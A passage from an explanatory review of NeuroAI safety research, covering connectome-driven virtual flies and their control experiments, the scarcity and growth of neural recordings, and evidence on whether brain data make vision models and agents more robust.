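where h is the activity of the worm's neurons, m is the part of it in the motor neurons, s is the set of readings from the fly's body, and u is the set of torques on the legs. The worm's wiring fixes W, a random draw fixes R, and only D changes during training. A walking fly's joint angles repeat with every step, so random mixtures of them repeat as well, and the worm's neurons end up cycling in time with the fly's legs. Their activity carries enough information about the legs for the decoder to learn which torques should come next. Engineers call this approach reservoir computing. They feed a signal into a fixed network with complicated dynamics and train only the part that reads the result.

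The sphinx does not replicate Eon's system, in which the brain model selects among behaviours that separate controllers can already produce. The sphinx's decoder instead learns to produce walking from the worm's activity. But in both systems, the ability to walk is in a part trained on flies, outside the connectome.

### What the reviewers wanted

The journal eLife, which publishes papers with their reviews, released the study in August 2026. Its editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods.

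Brunton and colleagues assert that a randomly connected network would do just as well as the worm's connectome, but they did not test it. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked them to replace the worm's brain with a random network, a shuffled connectome and other simple dynamical systems. Without these controls, it remains possible that the worm's wiring helped. Two reviewers noted that crawling in worms and walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder might have converted one useful rhythm into another. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm to signals from the fly's legs, which is plausible, but testing a shuffled connectome would settle the question. The substitution may also work less well for behaviours that do not repeat, such as navigating by sight.

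If the team had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, the walking would have looked just as good. The reviewers' most awkward question was how the team would then have known that the model was meaningless.

### Testing the wiring

In a separate study, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control experiment missing from the worm work, but with a fly's connectome. They used the FlyWire connectome as the controller for Janelia's virtual fly. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the input and output networks, some properties of each neuron, and the rule for updating its activity. They first trained the controller to imitate an ordinary network that could already make the fly walk, then improved it by reinforcement learning.

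The researchers trained three other controllers in the same way. In one, they shuffled the connections but kept the number going into and out of each neuron the same. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, but the connections were placed entirely at random. The third was an ordinary layered network with more trainable parameters than the connectome controller. The table gives the average error in the virtual fly's orientation, in degrees.

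| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s, 3 cm/s | Turning at 7 rad/s, 3 cm/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly connectome | 4.96 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.84 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Layered network | 6.76 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring performed best in every condition, and the random network lost control in sharp turns, so the claim that any network will work is too strong, at least for harder movements. But a judge watching a fly walk in a straight line would struggle to spot a difference of three degrees.

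The connectome's advantage also doesn't show that the controller works like a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues gave every sensory neuron the same compressed summary of what the virtual fly sensed, so smell neurons received information about the legs, much as in the sphinx. The connectome still beat the other controllers after the researchers removed its synapse counts and the distinction between excitation and inhibition. Its layout seems to work well for a controller even with much of the biology missing.

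### When a constraint does not constrain

Biological constraints should make a model easier to infer from limited data. Wang-Chen and Ramdya compare this to completing a drawing of a vase from part of its outline, which is much easier for someone who knows that vases are usually symmetrical. The sphinx produced lifelike movement despite an absurd constraint because its trained decoder could compensate for it.

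This is a serious problem for the roadmap's argument that brain-like constraints steer a model towards safe solutions. If a flexible decoder can produce the same behaviour with a fly's connectome, a worm's or a shuffled one, then the connectome constrains the model very little. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent's behaviour would depend on how the decoder generalised, and knowing about flies would not help predict it. Mineault, the roadmap's lead author, makes a similar point about hobbyists who attached the new male connectome to video games. He writes that the connectome is "beside the point" where they trained a very flexible policy on top of it.

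The same could happen to a twin whose brain model was trained on recordings. If engineers fine-tune a large enough network between that model and the body, the network may learn to use little of the brain model's output. They could check by replacing the brain model with a scrambled one and retraining the network. If the agent then behaves just as well in every test, its behaviour is no evidence that the brain model matters.

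### Models that can be wrong

Brunton and colleagues still think useful virtual animals are possible. Their most important condition is that researchers connect the connectome's inputs and outputs to the right sensors and muscles. This will take much more work, because researchers have yet to accurately identify thousands of a fly's sensory and motor neurons. Brunton and colleagues also want better models of muscles and senses, and predictions that laboratories can test on living animals.

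Some connectome models already make such predictions. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a China Science Daily news article, describes how researchers at Janelia and in Tübingen simulated the fly's visual system in 2024. They took the wiring from the connectome and trained the network to detect moving objects in video. Its neurons then responded to movement much as the corresponding neurons do in recordings from real flies. Because each simulated neuron stands for a known type of cell, the recordings could have proved the model wrong. The sphinx could not be tested this way because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

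Brunton's own group has also used a connectome this way. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, activated one type of descending neuron at a time in a simulated nerve cord. The type that drove the strongest rhythm in the leg motor neurons was already known as a command neuron for walking. They pruned the network to a minimal circuit of three neurons that generates the rhythm, which gives experimenters a specific circuit to look for.

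The same news article describes a Janelia model, presented by Mason McGill in November 2026, that comes closer to Brunton's conditions. The team linked each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, activity in a group of its descending neurons resembled activity in living flies making similar movements. Activating those neurons during forward walking made the virtual fly turn, so they affect its behaviour rather than only reflecting it. Testing a version with shuffled wiring would show how much these results depend on the connectome.

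Defenders of the embodied Turing test can also reply that the sphinx would fail. Brunton and colleagues trained it only to walk, so a judge who put food nearby would soon notice that it did not try to eat. Testing in many environments makes this kind of trick harder, and some of the hobbyists' projects would fail too. One of them played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but only the track on which its creator had trained it. However, engineers can keep adding training environments until the judge runs out of new ones, so passing the test would be better evidence of fly-like behaviour than of a fly-like brain.

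### How far the objection reaches the virtual rats

The objection applies fully to the natural gait of the later virtual rats. SCAMPER's close match to how rats walk is no evidence that its controller works like a rat's brain, because a network unlike any brain could have produced the same gait.

The evidence for the 2024 virtual rat is stronger, because Aldarondo and colleagues checked its network against brain recordings and found that networks trained on other problems matched the brain less well. Building another controller that walks would not be enough to dismiss that result. The sphinx still raises a subtler doubt. Any network that receives signals from a moving body will have activity that follows the movement, as will many neurons in the motor cortex, so the two will show some resemblance whether or not the network is a faithful brain model. The study's comparisons remove part of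 this doubt. An untrained random network that received the same poses would be another useful comparison, since it would have the complicated dynamics without having learned to control a body.

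## Training on brain recordings: how much data exists and whether it makes models more robust

The 2024 virtual rat learned from video alone. An embodied digital twin would also learn from brain recordings. The roadmap proposes this as a possible way to rule out unsafe solutions that movement data alone would allow.

### Predicting the next moment

Suppose that y(t) is the activity of the recorded neurons in one time step and s(t) is what the animal senses. The model assigns a probability to each possible next step,

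p(y(t+1) | y(t), y(t−1), …, s(t)),

and training adjusts the network to make the activity that actually followed more probable. To simulate a brain, a program draws the next step from these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. The model's own mistakes then become part of its input, so small errors can build up.

*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, trained on zebrafish larvae. For a fish left out of the training data, the model's predicted spike probabilities were off by less than 0.02 on average, and its forecasts stayed stable when it ran on its own output. That error is hard to judge without a baseline. If neurons fired in 1% of time steps, a model that never predicted a spike would be off by only 0.01 on average.

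The zebrafish model also predicts behaviour, but the predicted swimming does not affect the stimuli the model receives next, so it still lacks the feedback loop through body and world that Mineault and colleagues require of a digital twin.

### How much data there is

Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives. The largest share of those hours comes from electrodes that doctors place inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. These electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells, so they provide coarse data for a human twin.

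Recordings of single neurons in animals total about 3.3 million neuron-hours, where one neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for an hour. Ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, hold more than 94% of the total. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, so the total equals less than three minutes of recording every neuron in one mouse brain. Many models already use a large share of the open data of their type, so their developers cannot download much more.

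A twin may not need every neuron. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one number describes both. The dimensionality of neural activity is roughly the number of such values needed to describe everything researchers can measure reliably. Mineault and colleagues estimate about 30 for *C. elegans*, hundreds for larval zebrafish, and between 10,000 and 1 million for the mouse.

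The mouse estimate is so wide because it is an extrapolation. In the recordings, dimensionality d grew with the number of recorded neurons N approximately as

d = c · N^α,

with α between 0.5 and 0.91 depending on the dataset. Recording ten times as many neurons therefore revealed three times as many dimensions in one dataset and eight times as many in another. The estimates also depend on what the animal was doing. A mouse sitting quietly probably uses fewer patterns of activity than one escaping from a cat, and a safety argument has to cover the unusual situations.

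### The timing objection

Mineault and colleagues also fitted trends to recordings published since 1990. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, which films neurons that light up when they are active. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, likewise finds that the exponential trend has held and extends to imaging. Over the nine years to 2035, these rates imply growth by factors of

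2^(9/5.2) ≈ 3.3 for electrodes and 2^(9/1.6) ≈ 49 for imaging.

A laboratory that records 1,000 neurons with electrodes today could thus expect to record about 3,300 in 2035, but the roadmap predicts that recordings of 10,000 will be common by then. Going from 10,000 neurons to all 70 million in a mouse would take another 66 years at the pace that gives the 3,300 figure. Accuracy tends to rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in data, so a 3.3-fold increase yields only about half that amount.

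Imaging is predicted to reach far more neurons, 10 million in 2035. But the large mouse imaging projects described below held the animal's head still under a microscope and recorded within about half a millimetre of the brain's surface. Many of the small groups of cells that may produce an animal's drives lie far deeper.

AI is developing on a different schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

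Mineault and colleagues accept that recording every neuron in larger animals will not become feasible in time to matter for AI safety. They propose combining partial recordings, and they think concerted investment could make progress faster than the trend, especially for electrodes. Another option is to choose a smaller animal, since whole-brain recording is already feasible in species with fewer than a million neurons, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a LessWrong post. A twin of a fish larva could be ready sooner, but it would be much further from a human twin, the roadmap's ultimate goal.

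### A twin of the mouse visual cortex

Learning from recordings works well in at least one part of the brain. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a sensory digital twin of the mouse visual cortex. The team, which includes the roadmap author Andreas Tolias, trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos.

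One part of the network uses the position of the mouse's eyes to compute what the mouse sees. Another processes its running speed and pupil size. A shared core, which holds most of the network's capacity, turns this information into visual features, and a separate readout for each neuron combines the features into a predicted response. To model a new mouse, the researchers froze the core and trained only the other parts.

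Each model's score was the correlation between its predicted responses and the recorded ones, scaled so that a perfect model would get 1 despite the noise in the recordings. On new natural videos, models with the shared core passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of data from the new mouse, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with types of stimuli absent from all the training data, including still images, flashing dots and moving noise. For drifting striped patches, models with the shared core passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural video, while models without it again needed over an hour.

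This out-of-distribution generalisation came from pooling brain data across animals, which is encouraging for the roadmap, but the model captures only about 42% of the explainable variation, a rough estimate from squaring the correlation of 0.65. The new stimuli were all pictures on a monitor, and the mice could not affect them. Like any sensory digital twin, the model has no body, and Wang and colleagues point out that it covers only parts of the visual system under passive viewing. The generalisation is also in predicting neural activity, and a system that used the model's features may or may not make fewer mistakes.

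### Borrowing robustness from a brain

Experiments on image classifiers come closer to measuring safety. A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still fail on an adversarial image, in which an attacker has changed each pixel by at most a small amount ε to cause a mistake. People are much harder to fool this way.

As far as Mineault and colleagues know, nobody has simply trained a network to imitate neural activity at scale and then tested its robustness. Researchers have instead added brain data to the training of ordinary classifiers. In outline, the network minimises

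L = L(labels) + λ · L(brain),

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises differences from the brain, and λ sets the balance. To calculate the second term, a program can check whether pairs of images that produce similar responses in a mouse's neurons also produce similar activity in the network.

The table gives examples from four studies that Mineault and colleagues collected. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, and IT is a later area involved in recognising objects.

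| Neurons recorded | Use of the data | Test images | Gain in accuracy over an ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 in mouse V1 | Match similarities between responses | Random noise added | 22.5% |
| 188 in macaque IT | Match patterns of response | Adversarial, same image set | 20.9% |
| 188 in macaque IT | Match patterns of response | Adversarial, different image set | 11.1% |
| 102 in macaque V1 | Build a V1-like first stage | Strongly adversarial | 37.1% |
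| 458 in macaque V1 | Predict responses as a second task | Altered images | 9.0% |

These gains are large, and surprisingly few neurons were enough to produce them. However, some of the attacks were very weak. The 20.9% gain was for ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

A bigger problem is that most of the studies compared their networks with ones that had no protection. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial images and add them to the training set. To compare this with training on brain recordings, Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. When training data were scarce, a student network that learned only from labels got 45% of adversarial examples right. Matching the robust network's internal activity raised this to 62%,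 while adversarial training raised it to 68%. Using both added at most one more percentage point, and they estimate that developers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power for adversarial training.

In a second simulation, adding noise to the activity that the student had to match reduced the benefit and eventually eliminated it. Real recordings are noisy, so a sensory digital twin might help by supplying cleaner estimates of the same responses. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to more robust networks is rather narrow, though they remain hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire better algorithms. They also note that no theory explains why the brain data help. Part of the effect may come from networks relying more on coarse image features, which engineers could encourage without animal recordings.

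Comparisons of already trained networks have also given mixed results. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covered 118 vision models. According to the summary in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), the more human-like models tended to resist adversarial images better, but the relationship depended on how the researchers measured likeness. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks resembled each other closely but diverged from recordings of the macaque visual cortex, so a network can evidently become robust without becoming more like a brain.

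### Mice and agents on the same task

Classifiers don't act, so a competition at NeurIPS 2025 is more relevant to embodied twins. In *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025), mice ran on a floating ball through a virtual landscape of trees and grass, and had five seconds to reach a target. Competitors used reinforcement learning to train artificial agents on the same task, in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents in three further, secret visual conditions. The robustness score was the average of an agent's mean success rate and its success rate in its worst condition.

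A separate contest measured how well activity in each agent's visual network predicted the activity of neurons in the mice. The organisers barred competitors from training on neural data because they wanted to know whether a resemblance to the brain would emerge from training on the task alone.

Pham, Dao and colleagues won both contests, but with different networks. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026), they report that a small network with two convolutional layers scored 95.4% for robustness, with 94% success in its worst condition. Much of the improvement came from simply rescaling the input's brightness. A 24-layer network that they had also tried for robustness averaged 81% success but only 51% in its worst condition. The small network ranked only 13th on likeness to the mouse brain, where the team's much deeper network came first.

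The 13th place is weak evidence because the scores were so close. The likeness score is an average correlation, and the deep network scored 0.152 against 0.145 for the small one. Different training runs and stages of the deep design varied by almost as much. The results show that an agent can become very robust on this task without neural data, but not that robustness conflicts with likeness to a brain.

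Keller, Tornell and colleagues found a much closer match to the brain in zebrafish (*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, 2025). When researchers hold a larval zebrafish's head still and its swimming no longer moves the scene around it, it struggles, gives up for a while, and tries again. The team gave a virtual fish a fixed memory of how water normally responds to swimming. Its reward depended on changes in the mismatch between that memory and what it was experiencing, and it learned to switch between effort and rest as real fish do. Its network accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in recordings of neurons and glia (supporting cells) from across the brain, more than the networks of agents with other built-in rewards did.

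The match covers only the moments around one kind of switch, when activity is almost identical from fish to fish. The virtual fish is still interesting for the proposal because its goals are internal to it. However, the researchers chose the reward with fish in mind rather than extracting it from the recordings. They tested whether the agent behaved like a fish, but not whether it was safe.

Caution is closer to what people mean by safety, and *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) measured something like caution in mice and artificial agents. Standard agents crossed an arena in about 7 steps and never waited at the start, while real mice took about 14 steps and explored more carefully. When the researchers penalised variable outcomes during training, the agents also took about 14 steps, although they did not hug the walls as mice do. The researchers identified the agents' lack of caution by observing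 mice, and corrected much of it by changing the training objective.

None of these projects trained an embodied agent on neural activity and then measured its safety. They used brain data to train classifiers, which had no bodies, but not to train the embodied agents.

### Collecting the missing recordings

Digital twins of freely moving animals need long recordings of brain activity and behaviour together, and some such recordings now exist. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London reports continuous recordings of up to seven days from freely moving mice, using thin silicon probes called Neuropixels. *Towards foundation models of naturalistic collective social‑neural dynamics* describes 17 groups of three or four mice that were filmed living together for a week and had their brain activity recorded with wireless devices. Social recordings are especially relevant to safety because cooperation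 and aggression hardly appear in data from a mouse on its own.

Netholabs, a British start-up, wants to do this on a much larger scale. Its founder, Catalin Mitelut, presented a plan for continuous multi-day datasets in *A blueprint for advancing neurethological research platforms* (2024). The company's entry in the PL Network directory lists automated data collection among its research aims, and scaling laws for whole brain emulation and for uploading human minds as its ultimate goal. Mitelut's profile there mentions developing the first rodent digital twins, but this and the other statements describe intentions rather than results.

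*Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, September 2026) proposes a mouse twin with more of a body than the virtual rats have. It would have a skeleton, muscles and tendons reconstructed from several kinds of scan, and a sense of touch that its simulated nervous system would use to adjust the next movement. This paper is also a plan. The mouse's neurons would follow a simplified equation from the 1960s for how a nerve cell fires and recovers, so, unlike the roadmap's twins, it would not get its brain activity from recordings.

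### The capability objection

Better recordings might make AI more powerful without making it safer. The roadmap favors approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. Netholabs presents the same sort of data differently. On its website, it describes itself as building "general intelligence at biological efficiency" and promises more efficient AI and more capable robots. It makes no comparable claims there about safety, although it lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds work on AI risk, among its partners and affiliations.

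A few million neuron-hours may well do little to speed up an industry that already trains on most of the internet, as defenders of the roadmap could argue, but data that scarce would probably not make an agent much safer either. If recordings ever become rich enough to give a model an animal's caution, they could probably also give it the animal's quick learning and skilled movement, which companies will have more reason to pay for.

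Researchers can choose recordings that help more with robustness than with building better robots. Mineault and colleagues recommend measuring how neurons respond to adversarial images, because existing datasets contain almost only ordinary ones. Such recordings would be useful mainly for robustness, whereas week-long recordings of mice going about their normal activities would be at least as useful for robotics.
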